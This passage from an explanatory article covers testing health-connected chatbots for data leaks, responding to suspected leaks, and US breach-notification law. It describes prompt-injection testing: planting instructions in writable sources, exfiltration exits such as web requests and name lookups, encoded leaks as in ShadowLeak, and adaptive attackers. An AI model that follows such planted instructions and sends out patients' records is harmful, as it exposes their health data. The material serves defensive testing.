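| Store | Example of a marker | What it means if it appears elsewhere |
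|---|---|---|
| Lab results | A test called "serum velorin" | The chatbot exposed the synced record |
| Visit notes | A clinic called "Quillmere House" | It exposed free text that most tasks don't need |
| Memory | An allergy to "tambrine" | It carried a saved fact into the wrong chat |
| Past chats | A relative called "Aunt Ostrava" | It drew on old conversations |

Next, the tester uses the inventory of routes to place a harmless instruction in each source that outsiders can write to. The instruction might ask the chatbot to open a page on a server the tester owns. If each source has its own page, the server's log shows which instructions the chatbot followed. One document should also contain a false statement about the invented patient, to test whether it leads to bad advice, which a log of outgoing data wouldn't show. Before testing another company's live service, the tester should check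 what that company's security testing rules allow.

The tester then makes ordinary requests, such as a summary of the week's mail, and watches every exit: web requests, images, link previews, name lookups, sent messages, invitations and shared files. Searching for the word "velorin" isn't enough, because a model can encode the data before sending it, as happened in the ShadowLeak attack. Any unexpected request to the test server should count as a failure, even if it seems to contain nothing. Sending a marker through each exit at the start also helps, because it shows whether the monitor would detect a leak there.

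Some leaks appear only later, so a few days after the first round the tester should open new chats and ask for a packing list, a letter to an employer and advice on a related health question. The health question is needed because planted memories rarely surface in unrelated chats. A colleague who hasn't seen the invented record can then read the letter and try to guess what is wrong with the patient, which catches hints that a text search would miss.

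A chatbot that refuses every request would pass all of these tests, so the tester also needs ordinary tasks with known correct results. The chatbot should chart the invented lab values, send them to a doctor whose address is on file, and tell the patient to fast if a genuine letter says so. The tester runs these tasks with and without the defences and reports the completion rate beside the leak rate. Small samples make the completion rate imprecise too. If the chatbot completes 36 of 40 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%.

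The result applies only to the model, connectors and settings tested. The tester should record all three and repeat the test whenever one changes, including when the provider replaces the model.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose 300 attempts produce no leaks. If each attempt has a probability *p* of leaking, the chance of 300 clean attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives almost the same limit (3/300 = 1%). Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean attempts.

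The limit for each individual route is much weaker. If the tester spreads 300 attempts evenly over the 32 routes in the earlier example, each gets about nine, and nine clean attempts are compatible with a leak rate of up to 28%. Testing only the eight routes that expose the record itself allows about 37 attempts each and lowers the limit to about 8%. If a marker does leak, the developer fixes the cause and the tester restarts the count, because the earlier attempts tested a different system.

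An attack success rate of 1% is high when an attacker can keep trying, because the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even at 0.1%, a million sessions that each contain a hostile document would produce 1,000 leaks on average.

The limits and the 63% figure assume that attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the chance of the next. Sending the same email 300 times breaks this assumption because it mostly tests one wording. An adaptive attacker also breaks it by learning from each failure, so their fiftieth attempt may have a much better chance than their first.

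A chatbot might always resist 999 out of 1,000 wordings and always obey the remaining one. Randomly worded attempts would then succeed 0.1% of the time, and a set of 300 would miss the weak wording about 74% of the time. An attacker who found that wording could reuse it in every message, so the million sessions could produce close to a million leaks instead of 1,000.

For this reason, the test should include a round in which a skilled person studies the defences and has a fixed number of hours to get a marker out. The report should state whether they succeeded and how long it took, and shouldn't combine this result with the 300 attempts into one percentage.

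### What to do after a suspected leak

If a patient finds an email in their sent folder with their cholesterol results, addressed to someone they don't recognize, they should first stop further leaks. They should leave any deleting until last, because it can destroy evidence of what happened.

1. Disconnect the sources. In ChatGPT, as of early November 2026, hospital accounts are under Health, then Accounts, while OpenAI puts the Apple Health control in a separate menu in the Health tab. The mailbox needs disconnecting too, because the hostile message may still be in it. The patient should also stop any scheduled tasks and always-on agents. A screenshot of the list of past health chats takes a few seconds and is worth taking first.
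2. End all sessions. The patient signs out on every device and changes the password, using a computer they believe is clean. This shuts out a thief who has a stolen session token.
3. Preserve evidence. This includes the chat, the suspicious email or file, the times and the permission settings. Through its Privacy Portal, OpenAI lets users export their personal data, including data used in Health. The patient should request this soon, since OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days of disconnection. They shouldn't ask another connected chatbot to examine the hostile file.
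4. Inspect memory and past actions. ChatGPT can change the medication list in the Health profile when asked to in a conversation, so the patient should compare that list with the pharmacy's. They should also look for unfamiliar memories, sent messages, calendar invitations, shared files and mail forwarding rules.
5. Revoke access and shared links. Removing a connector from the chatbot may leave its permission in place elsewhere, so the patient should also check the mail provider, the patient portal and any intermediary, such as HealthEx.
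6. Report the leak, then delete what is no longer needed. The patient should ask the provider to keep its logs before deleting planted memories and affected chats. OpenAI asks users to leave medical information out of their first message to support. Chats that might matter in a lawsuit need legal advice first. If the chatbot may have given false advice, the patient's doctor needs to know.

Identity theft can occur months after a leak. In its sample breach notices, the US Federal Trade Commission advises people to check their medical records and insurance statements for treatment they don't recognize. It also suggests a credit freeze, which lasts until the person lifts it, or a fraud alert, which lasts a year.

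### What the user can and can't see

Data can leak without anything appearing in the user's sent folder. Several of the attacks described earlier sent data from the provider's own servers and left no trace on the user's device.

| Question | What the user can check | What only the provider's logs could show |
|---|---|---|
| What did the chatbot read? | Sources named in the reply | Every record and message it retrieved |
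| What did it send? | Sent mail, invitations, shared files | Web requests, name lookups and traffic from code |
| What did it change? | Current memories, profile and settings | When each one changed, and what caused it |
| Who used the account? | Unfamiliar chats and any list of signed-in devices | The session behind each request |

Eligible administrators of OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu workspaces can review supported app activity through its Compliance Platform. OpenAI doesn't mention a similar record for personal accounts, or specify in its privacy notice whether a data export includes outgoing requests. A patient therefore has to ask OpenAI what left the account and rely on its answer.

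### When a company has to tell users about a breach

HIPAA, including its duty to notify patients of breaches, almost certainly doesn't apply to consumer chatbots, according to experts quoted in CyberScoop's *Your AI doctor doesn’t have to follow the same privacy rules*. This gap may soon affect more people, because a federal rule issued in November makes it free to transfer records to personal health apps, according to Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026).

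The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* is meant for companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. It applies to a company that offers a "personal health record", an electronic record of identifiable health information that can draw on more than one source and is managed mainly for the individual. The FTC amended the rule in 2024, and the changes took effect on 29 July.

The FTC's examples show that coverage can depend on where the information comes from. A website where people log in, enter symptoms and receive possible diagnoses isn't covered if its users are its only source of information, but it is covered if it also collects their location automatically.

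ChatGPT with Health connected appears to meet this definition, since it draws on hospital portals and Apple Health for the user's benefit. Lawyers at Hooper Lundy wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch Health Focused Version of Consumer LLMs* that the rule may apply to both companies' tools, and the National Law Review published a similar view of Copilot Health. Copilot Health may be covered even though it doesn't store the connected records, because the definition depends on whether a product can draw on several sources. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether the rule covers any of these products.

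Ordinary chats about symptoms are a harder case because the FTC requires a product to relate "more than tangentially" to health, and a general chatbot has many other uses. But a company that advertises a health feature would struggle to argue that the feature is only tangentially about health.

A breach occurs when someone acquires unsecured health data without the individual's authorization. If a hidden instruction made the chatbot send a lab result to a stranger, that would seem to be a breach. If the user sent a letter without noticing that the chatbot had included a diagnosis, that probably wouldn't be one, because the user chose to send the letter. Unauthorized sharing by a company also counts. In 2023 the FTC fined GoodRx, a prescription discount service, $1.5 million for failing to report that it had shared users' health data with advertisers.

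"Unsecured" broadly means unencrypted. The FTC says in its guidance for businesses that a company needn't notify anyone if an employee loses a laptop containing only encrypted records. A company whose chatbot decrypts a result and sends it out as plain text would not be exempt.

If a leak exposes the records of 700 people, 520 in Texas and 180 in Ohio, the company must notify all of them without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must notify the FTC at the same time, because at least 500 people are affected. It must also inform the news media in Texas, where more than 500 people are affected, but not in Ohio. For a breach affecting fewer than 500 people, the company can report to the FTC once a year.

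The 60 days start when any employee, other than the person responsible for the breach, knows or reasonably should know about it. A patient's message to customer support could therefore start the 60 days. If the company finds that someone had unauthorized access to the data, the FTC presumes that they also acquired it unless the company has reliable evidence that they didn't. Good logs can provide that evidence, so they help the company as well as the patient.

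#### Whether the FTC will enforce the rule

The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, more than a decade after issuing it (Tatum, *Ring the Alarm*, 2026). In July 2026 it accused the telehealth company Hims & Hers of sharing health data with advertisers but didn't use the rule, although it had in similar earlier cases (Venable, *FTC and States Take Action Against Hims & Hers*, 2026).

In September 2026 the FTC also withdrew a 2021 policy statement that had applied the rule to health apps, but it didn't repeal the rule. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* cites the 2024 amendments as one reason the older statement was unnecessary. A spokesperson confirmed to CyberScoop that those amendments still cover health apps.

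A company could challenge the rule in court. The FTC itself published a statement in 2024 objecting that the new definitions cover too many apps and are "not consistent with the statute". Tatum considers the amendments lawful but warns that inconsistent enforcement has made them easier to attack. Patients can do little on their own, because US courts generally require harm beyond a broken privacy promise before someone can sue. It would be unwise to treat the lack of a breach notice as evidence that nothing leaked.

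### Decision lists

A patient connecting their own records can:

- Upload a single lab result when one is enough, which limits what any leak can expose.
- Disconnect the mailbox, or set Health to "Always ask" and refuse in chats that read email, which keeps strangers' instructions away from the records.
- Leave Lockdown Mode on when asking about old results, which closes several routes for stolen data.
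- Write letters to employers and landlords in a default temporary chat, which keeps connected records out of them.
- Delete old health chats after saving anything useful, which leaves less for a thief or a breach.

A developer building a connection can:

- Return only the fields a task needs, which keeps the rest of the record away from a deceived model.
- Check recipients in ordinary code, which blocks messages to an address supplied by an attacker.
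- Block every outgoing connection the product doesn't need, including name lookups, which closes hidden channels.
- Treat memories that came from outside text as untrusted, which limits attacks that take effect in later chats.
- Run the marker test after every change, which catches leaks that an update has introduced.

An organization can:

- Keep patients' data in products covered by a Business Associate Agreement, which reduces the risk that staff will disclose it unlawfully.
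- Require an administrator's consent for new apps, which stops most employees from granting access to a criminal.
- Allow write actions only where outsiders can't see the result, which prevents leaks through shared channels.
- Confirm that administrators can read the activity logs before anyone connects sensitive data, which avoids a leak that nobody can trace.
- Name a contact for breach reports in every supplier's contract, which reduces the delay before patients learn that they need to protect themselves.
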